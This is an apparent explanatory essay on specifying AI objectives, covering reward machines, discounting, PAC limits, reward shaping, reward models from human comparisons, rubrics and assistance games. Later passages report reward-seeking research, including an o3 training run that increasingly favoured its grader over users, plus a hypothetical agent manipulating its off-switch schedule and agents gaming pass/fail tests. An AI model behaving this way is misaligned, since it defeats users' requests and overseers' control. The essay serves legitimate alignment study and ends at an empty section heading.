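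A policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the formula. An agent that maximises this score therefore has a reason to keep adding precautions as long as they make success even slightly more likely, as the broom does with its cauldron.

### From formula to reward machine

To give rewards for a formula, a program has to keep track of the robot's progress. It can do this with an automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as events occur. A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs rewards. The one for ¬wet U charger needs only three states:

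| Current state | Event | New state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Neither of the events below | Searching | 0 |
| Searching | Robot touches the wet floor | Failed | 0 |
| Searching | Robot reaches the charger | Charged | 1 |

The episode ends when the machine enters "Failed" or "Charged". *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar machine for a robot that must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. It has an extra state for when the robot is carrying coffee, so the robot earns 1 for reaching the office with coffee and nothing for reaching it without. This state supplies the memory that a Markov reward may need. The robot chooses its actions using both its position and the machine's state, so standard learning algorithms apply.

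A reward machine has limited memory, so it can't keep an unlimited count of visits to a room, for example. It also relies on a labelling function to determine which statements are true at each step. If the robot's sensor fails to detect a clear puddle, the robot can drive through it and still earn the full reward.

### How discounting changes the goal

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. As Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, a learner that first reaches its target at step k then earns γᵏ instead of 1. Suppose the robot can take a risky route, which takes 2 steps and succeeds 85% of the time, or a safe route, which takes 10 steps and always succeeds:

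| Discount factor γ | Risky route: 0.85 × γ² | Safe route: γ¹⁰ | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.85 | 1.00 | Safe |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.90 | Safe |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.35 | Risky |

The goal was to maximise the chance of success, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the robot takes the route that fails more often. It switches to the more reliable route only when γ rises above about 0.98, the point where γ⁸ = 0.85.

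Discounting by 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance at every step that the robot breaks down for good. The risky route's value of 0.69 is the robot's chance of reaching the charger if such breakdowns can happen. Hurrying may be sensible if the battery really is about to fail. Otherwise, the robot is taking the risky route to avoid an imaginary danger that the designer added by discounting.

A higher discount factor helps only if the designer knows how slow the safe route might be. If that route took 1,000 steps, the factor would have to be above about 0.9998. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which no factor is high enough for every environment. One action reaches the target immediately half the time and otherwise never does. Another leads to a waiting state, from which the agent has a small chance ε of reaching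 the target at each step, so it is certain to get there eventually. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the gamble scores 0.495 and the certain route 0.09. For any γ below 1, the gamble scores higher if ε is small enough.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that this problem has no general solution with discounted rewards. Even for the simple goal of reaching a target, no discounted reward is guaranteed to favour the right policy when the transition probabilities are unknown. This holds even if the reward can depend on the whole history, so a better reward machine would not help.

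Several methods use rewards to approximate a pass/fail goal written in linear temporal logic (LTL). According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), researchers first proposed LTL goals for model-free reinforcement learning in 2014, but others later found cases in which that translation into rewards was wrong. Later methods have adjustable settings, such as discount factors, and match the formula exactly only in a limit that the settings can never reach. For any particular environment, some setting short of the limit may be good enough, but finding it requires knowing the environment's transition probabilities.

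### Rewards that keep the goal intact

A deadline removes the distortion. If the robot has H steps to reach the charger, the designer can wait until step H and then give a reward of 1 if the run satisfied the formula. Discounting then shrinks every successful run's reward by the same factor, so it can't change which policy is best. The safe route is best at any discount factor if the deadline is 10 steps. If the deadline is 5 steps, the risky route is best because it is more likely to meet the goal in time.

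If there is no deadline, the designer can use the average reward per step over an endless run. Suppose the machine gives 1 at every step once the robot has charged, as long as it has never touched the wet floor, and 0 at all other steps. A successful run then averages 1, however long the journey took, and a failed run averages 0. The risky route scores 0.85 and the safe one 1, matching their chances of success. Alur and colleagues prove that average rewards work for goals of reaching a target and for goals of staying safe.

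Goals that must be met repeatedly, forever, are harder to express as rewards. Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger, and the designer gives a reward of 1 for each step it spends there. A policy that is certain to return once every 1,000 steps averages 0.001 per step. A policy that has a 10% chance of never finding the charger, and a 90% chance of reaching it and staying permanently, averages 0.9. The second policy earns more reward, although only the first is certain to meet the goal. Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine whose only input is the labels can handle this goal in every environment. They left open whether a machine fitted to the environment's states and actions could solve the problem.

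*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for every LTL formula, even without knowing the transition probabilities. The machine needs memory for a goal such as visiting a petrol station exactly once. Without it, a car that visits once and then stays at home has the same long-run average reward as one that never leaves home.

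### What finite experience can guarantee

Even if the rewards favour the right policy, the robot still has to find it. The usual standard for a learning algorithm is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms that meet this standard exist for discounted rewards.

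Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which we can always tell whether a run satisfies it. "Reach the charger within ten steps" meets this condition. "Eventually reach the charger" doesn't, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet might still do so later. "Never cross the wet floor" doesn't either, because a robot that has avoided the wet floor so far might still cross it later.

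The proof relies on environments that look identical for a long time. Suppose one of two buttons opens the way to the charger and the other locks the robot in a cupboard, but each press works only with probability p and otherwise does nothing. Always pressing the right button eventually succeeds with certainty, while always pressing the wrong one never does. Until a press works, the robot has no evidence about which button is which and can only guess. After N presses, the chance that nothing has happened is (1 − p)ᴺ, and a guess is wrong half the time in at least one of the two possible arrangements. To keep the failure probability below δ, the robot therefore needs

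½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

| Chance p that a press works | Presses needed for 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | At least 16 |
| 0.001 | At least 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | About 1.6 million or more |

Because p could be arbitrarily small, no number of presses chosen in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on an environment of this kind, with p ranging from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of samples the algorithms needed for a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

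Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for goals of staying safe. Suppose a robot must stay dry forever and can park in either of two bays. One has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaking at each step, and the other never leaks. The first is certain to flood eventually, so its value is 0, while the other's is 1. The robot's success depends on a difference so small that it might not notice it in a lifetime of observation. Discounting gives little weight to the distant future, so such a distant leak hardly matters. This makes goals easier to learn but also distorts them.

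A designer can avoid the impossibility result by setting a deadline or by knowing something about the environment. For example, if every possible transition has at least a 1% chance of occurring, the robot can work out how long to keep pressing. The designer can also use an algorithm that reports how far its policy might be from the best one, although in the worst case this bound is uninformative.

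Recent work has obtained stronger guarantees within these limits. Le and colleagues showed that an agent can learn the best policy for any LTL formula in the limit of endless experience. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, bound the agent's total shortfall while it learns. This total is the sum, over all episodes so far, of the gap between the best possible chance of success and that of the policy used. For goals like ¬wet U charger, the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes cuts the bound on the average shortfall to about a tenth. They assume a known lower limit on the transition probabilities.

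Palasamudram and colleagues replace that assumption with a series of guesses. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and it limits both the target error and the failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. Eventually the guess is low enough to be correct, and the error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so only the best policies remain. For the robot's two routes, the gap is 0.15, so the error limit of 1/8 at stage 3 is small enough. Because the failure probabilities add up to a finite number, the algorithm will, with probability 1, output only optimal policies after some finite stage.

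However, the algorithm can't detect when it has reached that stage, so a robot may have the right policy long before anyone can confirm it. In tests on nine standard problems, the algorithm's policies typically settled by stage 2, but on one of these problems its upper and lower bounds on the chance of success began to converge only at about stage 16.

### Why pass/fail rewards are slow to learn from

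A pass/fail reward gives no information until the agent first succeeds. Suppose the robot needs ten correct moves in a row and begins by choosing among four directions at random. It will succeed about once in a million attempts, and until it does, a run that ends next to the charger earns the same reward as one that never leaves the cupboard. A language model that earns a reward only when its finished program passes every test has a similar problem.

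Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that designing rewards mixes two jobs, stating what the agent should accomplish and guiding it while it learns. Rewards added for guidance can easily change the goal. If a robot earns 1 point for charging and the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for every step towards the charger, the robot can earn 5 points by stepping back and forth for 100 steps.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe form for such bonuses in 1999. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as a measure of its closeness to the charger, and adds this bonus when the agent moves from s to s′:

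γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving closer now earns a bonus, and moving away again takes it back. The proof that this preserves the goal adds up the discounted bonuses over an episode of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials in the middle cancel. If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't affect that because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's score therefore changes by the same amount. If the final potential isn't 0, a robot can keep extra reward for ending near the charger without reaching it.

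Shaping can speed up learning, but it also preserves any mistake already in the reward and any distortion of the goal caused by discounting. With γ = 0.9 and a starting potential of 0.5, the risky route's score falls from 0.69 to 0.19 and the safe route's from 0.35 to −0.15, so the robot still prefers the risky route.

The designer can derive a potential from the reward machine itself. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that treats the machine as a small decision problem and uses the value of each state as the potential. For the coffee robot with γ = 0.9, carrying coffee has a value of 1 and not yet having it has a value of 0.9. The penalty is then 0.09 for each step without coffee, zero for picking it up, and 0.9 for stepping on a decoration before finding it. This helps with tasks that have several stages, but it doesn't help the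 charging robot find its way, because that robot's machine stays in "Searching" for the whole journey.

Another approach is to make the formula more detailed to help the agent learn. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar et al., 2026) presents a method for this, AutoSpec, and proves that any run satisfying the refined formula also satisfies the original. However, the refined formula may exclude some runs that satisfy the original. For example, if it required the robot to go through the hall, it would rule out a route through the kitchen, even if that route were safer.

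### Scoring how well a formula holds

A designer can also replace the pass/fail result with a robustness score, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates the formula. The score is positive if the formula holds and negative if it doesn't. These scores are common in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as distance and temperature. The rules are simple:

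- "x is at least c" scores x − c.
- "Not a" reverses the sign of a's score.
- "a and b" takes the lower of the two scores, and "a or b" takes the higher.
- "Always a" takes a's lowest score over time, and "eventually a" takes its highest.

Suppose the robot counts as charging when it is within 0.5 metres of the charger. At each step, "charger" scores 0.5 minus the robot's distance from the charger, and "not wet" scores its distance from the wet floor. Four runs then compare as follows:

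| Run | Closest to charger | Closest to wet floor | Pass/fail reward | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops far away | 5 m | 2 m | 0 | −4.5 |
| Stops nearby | 1 m | 2 m | 0 | −0.5 |
| Charges after skirting the puddle | 0 m | 0.1 m | 1 | 0.1 |
| Charges after keeping well clear | 0 m | 2 m | 1 | 0.5 |

The robustness score differs between the two failures, which gives the robot something to learn from before it first succeeds. But it also differs between the two successes, although both are equally good under the goal. A wider margin may be useful if the puddle could spread, but a robot that maximises the margin is no longer maximising its chance of success. Suppose one route always scores 0.1, while another scores 0.5 nine times out of ten and −0.5 otherwise. The second route has the higher average, 0.4, but fails 10% of the time.

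Maximising robustness turns a goal to satisfy back into a quantity to maximise. If a broom's goal is to deliver at least 90 litres, its robustness score is the number of litres minus 90. Delivering 100 litres scores 10, and delivering 5,000 litres scores 4,910. The threshold no longer affects which policy is best, because subtracting 90 from every total leaves their order unchanged. The charging robot's score can't grow this way, but only because the "charger" part of its formula can never score more than 0.5.

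Combining robustness scores also implicitly converts between their units. The score for two requirements joined by "and" is the lower of their individual scores, so if one is measured in metres and the other in battery percentage, the designer's choice of units determines which one sets the combined score.

Capping the score at 0 makes all successes equal again but still distinguishes between failures. However, the average capped score depends on how badly a policy fails as well as how often. A policy that misses by 0.1 metres in 10% of runs averages −0.01, which is better than the −0.05 of a policy that misses by 5 metres in 1% of runs. To keep the original goal, the designer can leave the pass/fail reward in place and use the robustness score as a potential. The state must record the highest and lowest scores so far, and the potential must be 0 when the episode ends. The robot gets graded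 feedback on its way to the charger, but the margin adds nothing to its final score.

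## What can be learned from people: a score, or a standard to meet?

A designer can write a formula for reaching a charger without crossing a wet floor, but not for a good poem or sound medical advice. For tasks like these, AI systems learn their objectives from people's judgements, and what they can learn depends on what people are asked. If people say which of two answers is better, a system can learn a score that ranks answers, but it needs other information to learn whether an answer is good enough.

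### From comparisons to a score

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. There is no correct answer. Few readers could say whether a poem deserves 7.3 or 8.1 out of 10, but many could pick a favourite. Developers therefore collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number r for each answer.

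The standard method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by e^(r(A)) gives the second, which contains only the difference between the two scores.

For each pair in the training data, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the answer the person chose. If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, P is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

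### The missing zero point

Suppose that a score of 0 really did mark the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers:

| Pair of answers | r(A) | r(B) | Chance that people prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both excellent | 9 | 7 | 88% |
| One acceptable, one not | 1 | −1 | 88% |
| Both unacceptable | −7 | −9 | 88% |

People would make the same choices in all three cases, so a reward model trained on those choices cannot distinguish them. The scores would fit the data equally well if 100 were added to each. The added constant can even differ between prompts, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the loss shows which answer should score higher, not whether either is good. If an answer about tax scores 5 and a recipe scores 3, the tax answer may still be worse.

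Comparisons between answers don't fix a zero point for the scores learned from them. This doesn't affect a maximiser's choice, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which answer scores highest. But a satisficer needs a fixed zero point, because a threshold of 3 means nothing if every score could just as well be 100 higher.

Sometimes no set of scores fits even the comparisons. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each score difference is 1 point. A must then score 2 points above C, so people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A only 62% of the time, no scores match all three figures. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that an exact fit exists only if the differences add up correctly around every such loop, and that uneven attention among raters generally breaks this condition. Training then finds a compromise,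 which can reverse the order people would choose on reflection. Even a reward model that fits the comparisons perfectly can misrepresent what people would choose on reflection, because it may capture a habit such as favouring the shorter answer.

### Letting people reject every answer

One way to supply a zero point is to let people reject all the answers they see. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give this "outside option" a score of 0. The score of an answer is then

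R(A) = ln(chance of choosing A / chance of rejecting everything)

If people choose A 60% of the time and reject everything 20% of the time, A scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If they choose A 5% of the time and reject everything 80% of the time, A scores about −2.8. A positive score means people would rather have the answer than nothing. The standard can vary with the prompt, since people may tolerate small errors in a story that they would reject in a factual answer. In an earlier dataset, people could mark both answers as invalid, but its developers removed those examples before training.

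Rho and Lee tested the idea on best-of-N sampling, a common procedure in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. They had a small language model continue film reviews. In place of a human rater, they used a second model that measures how positive a text is, and added random noise to its choices. A continuation counted as acceptable if its tone was more positive than negative. On 1,000 test prompts, the reward model approved 104 unacceptable continuations when N was 1 and 210 when N was 32, although the average quality of the chosen continuation rose. On a hard prompt, where nearly every continuation is bad, each extra one is another chance for a scoring error to give a bad continuation a score above zero.

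The remedy was to generate texts in two batches of 16 and require a higher score as the number of texts grew. The best text had to score 0.599 after the first batch or 0.748 after the second. If it met neither threshold, the system could decline to answer. This cut wrongly approved texts from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. A version that stopped at the first batch with a text scoring above 0 was over 22% faster than the standard procedure. It follows Simon's rule of taking the first satisfactory option, except that it examines options in batches. The test covered one simple quality and used simulated raters, whereas real people may disagree about what to reject.

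### Ratings, success classifiers and automatic checks

Raters can also give each answer a mark, such as 4 out of 5. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used a dataset in which people had both rated and compared the same answers. Reward models trained to predict the ratings outperformed those trained on the comparisons by a large margin. Ratings may not always have this advantage, because earlier work with models of about 70 billion parameters found little difference, and the comparison data left out pairs that people couldn't tell apart. Ratings also provide a standard only if raters agree on what a 4 means.

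A success classifier learns from a simpler label, 1 for success and 0 for failure. It converts its score s into a probability of success, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and its loss is −ln p for a success and −ln(1 − p) for a failure. Here the zero point is fixed, because a score of 0 means a 50% chance of success. If 88% of the answers that score 2 are correct, adding 2 to every score would raise the predicted probability for those answers from 88% to 98%, and the loss would rise. But an agent rewarded with p may keep working after it has succeeded.

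Developers of language models call such a classifier an outcome reward model. Lambert describes an early version that estimated, after each token of a solution to a school mathematics problem, how likely the solution was to end in the right answer. Because the label depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as a success. Process reward models address this by learning from labels for each step of a solution.

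For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result. A verifiable reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This gives a model a clear standard without a learned estimate of quality, although the standard is only what the program checks. Verifiable rewards also don't cover most of what people ask of a language model, such as advice that must be accurate, complete and careful.

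### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric divides a good answer into items that a judge can mark as met or not met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. Other language models wrote each question's rubric from a reference answer, with 7.5 items on average. During training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them.

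They compared two ways of using the rubric. In one, the judge marked each item separately and a formula added up the results:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the item's weight. A verifiable reward is a rubric with only one item. In the other scoring method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The main baseline was a rating on the same scale without a rubric.

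The judge's overall rating with a rubric gave the best results. It improved on the rating without one by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative improvements. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training questions and 1,000 test questions from HealthBench, separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

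| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubric added about 8 points without a reference answer and about 4 with one. This is good evidence that judges do better when they are told what to look for. It is weaker evidence for pass/fail items specifically, because all the rubric scores in the table come from overall ratings. HealthBench also marks answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the test may favour models trained this way. The improvement on multiple-choice questions avoids that problem but was smaller. The study didn't include a reward model trained on human comparisons, so it doesn't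 show that rubrics beat the Bradley–Terry method.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, makes the theoretical case against such reward models. It argues that a model learns a ranking from comparisons and the basis for that ranking from rubrics. It also cites a proof that over-optimisation of a learned score begins among the highest-scoring answers, where reward models can't reliably distinguish excellent answers from good ones.

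### What happens when the items are added up

Adding up a rubric's items turns them back into a single score, and the weights then determine how far meeting one item makes up for missing another. One rubric from Gunjal and colleagues concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives a total of 780 units of bicarbonate, but a safe answer recommends about 150 in the first four hours. In the summing version, the two essential items (the formula and the safe dose) have a weight of 1 each, three important items have 0.7 each, one optional item has 0.3 and one pitfall to avoid has 0.9, for a total of 5.3.

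An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other item scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. One that gives only the formula and the safe dose scores 2/5.3 = 0.38. An agent trained on this reward would favour the thorough answer with the dangerous dose. The designer could prevent this by giving 0 to any answer that fails an essential item, so that points from other items can't make up for the failure.

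The choice of weights may matter less than this example suggests, at least for average scores, which can hide a few dangerous answers. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that a sum can give the same reward to quite different patterns of results. They borrow a model from exam design, in which items differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate good answers from poor ones, and use the pattern of results to estimate an answer's underlying quality. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on this estimate scored 1.7 points higher across four benchmarks than one trained with the standard method. The estimate is still a single number, and it weights items by how informative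 they are, so a fatal error that is equally common in good and poor answers would count for little.

Training can also discard the standard that a rubric supplies. Gunjal and colleagues used a common method called group relative policy optimisation, which reinforces answers that score above the average of their group. Suppose four answers to a question score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The best answer is 0.15 above the average, as it would be if the scores were 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1, so training reinforces it equally strongly in both cases. If the reward is pass/fail and every answer in a group passes, none scores above the average, so training stops changing the model on questions it always gets right.

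Rubrics still have the advantage that people can read them and see which items an answer failed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists unsolved problems, including the cost of writing a rubric for every question and the lack of a theory connecting written criteria to stable numerical feedback. It also warns that models can learn to exploit a rubric's wording.

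### Learning from behaviour

People's behaviour also reveals what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, researchers often assume that the chance of choosing an option c is proportional to e^(βU(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so behaviour also doesn't determine the zero point of the utility scale.

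Behaviour may not even show which outcomes people prefer. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves βU unchanged, so someone who pursues good outcomes looks exactly like someone who pursues bad outcomes and reliably fails. The designer has to assume that people at least tend to choose what they value.

The method also needs an assumption about how people compare two pieces of behaviour, usually that they compare total reward. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its charger, and people watch two clips of three steps each. In one, the robot moves three steps closer to the charger, and in the other, three steps further away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so people who judged by total reward would be indifferent. Knox and co-authors proposed in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022) that people judge by regret, which measures how far the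 behaviour falls short of the best available. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 6, because the robot wasted three steps and needs three more to return to where it started.

Knox and co-authors found that regret predicted people's choices better than total reward in a simple delivery task, and that reward functions learned using a regret-based model of those choices led to better behaviour. Regret has a natural zero, but it marks the best possible outcome rather than one that is good enough. To judge regret, a rater also has to know the best option, which is easy on a small map and much harder for a long legal argument.

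### Agents that are unsure what people want

An agent could keep track of its uncertainty about the reward instead of settling on one estimate. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed this in 2016, and Russell calls the approach an assistance game. The person and the agent both pursue the person's objective, but only the person knows what it is. The agent therefore has a reason to observe, ask questions and accept correction.

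Suppose a broom thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants the cauldron filled, which would be worth 10, and a 40% chance that the owner wants it left alone, in which case filling it would be worth −10. It can go ahead, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the owner decide:

| What the broom does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Goes ahead | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
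| Lets the owner decide, if the owner never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Like Rho and Lee's outside option, the owner's off-switch provides a baseline for separating actions worth taking from those that aren't.

But the broom waits only because waiting has a higher expected value. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the broom goes ahead when e is above 40%. It also goes ahead when it is confident enough about what the owner wants. If it is 99% sure that the owner wants the cauldron filled, going ahead is worth 9.8, while waiting for an owner who errs 5% of the time is worth 9.4. The agent is still a maximiser, and its caution depends on staying uncertain when it should. If its list of possible objectives leaves out the true one, it can become confident in a wrong one.

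### Are preferences the right target?

All these methods treat preferences as evidence about a reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose AI system. People's preferences change over time, depend on context and come from deeper reasons and values. They are also incomplete. For example, someone may be unable to compare poverty in a democracy to material security without political freedom.

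The way developers collect data hides this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that raters usually have to choose one of two answers and can't report that they are incomparable. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, adds that the data look the same whether a choice of Lisbon over Barcelona reflects a preference, an arbitrary pick or a decision reached after long thought.

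Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. For broader systems, they propose standards that suit the AI's role and that the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant, for example, would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, help the user understand the options, and leave hard choices to the user. It would also respect the user's values as they develop and refuse to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current training already moves in this direction, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally like it.

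This changes what the judgements are about, but it doesn't by itself produce a goal that can be satisfied. Asking which of two answers is more helpful still yields only a difference in scores, and an assistant could become more helpful without limit. A condition such as "does not help the user to harm others" is different because an answer either meets it or doesn't. To learn such a condition, developers have to ask whether each answer meets it.

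Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest giving the agent itself incomplete preferences. An assistant that maximises its total reward across many requests has an incentive to persuade users to ask for easier things. Under their proposal, it would have preferences within each context but none between contexts, including between working and being off. However, an agent that can commit to a plan in advance might still interfere with its off-switch. Suppose that 90% of jobs are easy and 10% are hard, that the agent prefers easy jobs, and that it is off half the time whatever the job. It then does an easy job 45% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. If it arranges to be off for every hard job and four-ninths of the easy ones, it is still off half the time but does only easy jobs, which it prefers.

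Wang mainly objects that standards for a role can conflict, which produces the same hard choices. Wang also expects preferences to remain important because data on choices are abundant and because standards that rely on experts may be less democratic. Wang suggests giving an agent several reward functions with different but defensible weights, and treating a choice as hard when the functions rank the options differently. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 5 and 8. With 60% of the weight on cost, Lisbon wins by 6.8 to 6.2, and with 40% it loses by the same margin. Raising Lisbon's cost score to 8.5 changes neither result, just as a small improvement to one of two incomparable options doesn't make it the better one. Wang's proposal is conceptual and untested, and someone would still have to decide which weights are defensible.

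*Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the proposal and holds that standards for a role may sometimes override what people prefer. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree that preferences are the wrong target but distrust negotiation, because people with harmful values could negotiate harmful standards. They instead propose a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that an AI may not trade away. They say the AI should solve the user's problem as competently as it can within those limits, and can refuse if no useful answer meets them.

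They treat honesty as a limit because rewarding good outcomes could otherwise teach an AI to lie for the user's benefit, such as by exaggerating a treatment's chances so that a patient keeps taking it. But they concede that an absolute standard of honesty would drive users to other products. Their compromise lets an AI write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. People still have to decide where to draw that line, and those who reject the proposed minimum have no say in it.

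## Which failures follow from each choice in trained systems?

A designer chooses the reward for training but only indirectly influences the goal that the trained agent pursues. The form of the reward still affects what tends to go wrong. With a learned score, the usual failure is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving or begun to fall. With a pass/fail test, agents find ways to pass without doing the task.

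### The reward and the goal the agent acquires

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that care mainly about reward. Reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's decisions about rubbish and bins. If the robot later discovers that it could press the button itself, nothing in its training has made it value button presses. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead of the rubbish.

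Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner argues that their conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

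Turner limits the argument to a family of algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Turner accepts one such case, AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly maximises reward. Turner's essay left open another difficulty, which concerns language models. They learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so that training can strengthen reasoning about both from the start.

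*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) explains why the dispute is hard to settle by watching a model in training. A model that pursues reward, a model with a bundle of useful habits and a model with some unrelated long-term goal could all behave in ways that training favours.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues developed a way to separate some of these possibilities by training two copies of a model on different invented documents about what its grader (the program that scores its answers) prefers. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that the model's developer prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored the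 grader and followed its developer would have a negative gap.

They applied the test to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. Its preferences between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives an example from a late stage. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes the same trend in a model that relied more on hints about reward and less on direct instructions as training went on.

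These results count against the view that reward plays no part in what a model aims for. They don't refute Turner's main claim, because a model can follow a grader's preferences without valuing the reward signal for its own sake. It might care about the grader's approval or want to avoid modification, and the test doesn't distinguish between these motives. The models also lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release.

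### When the score rises and quality falls

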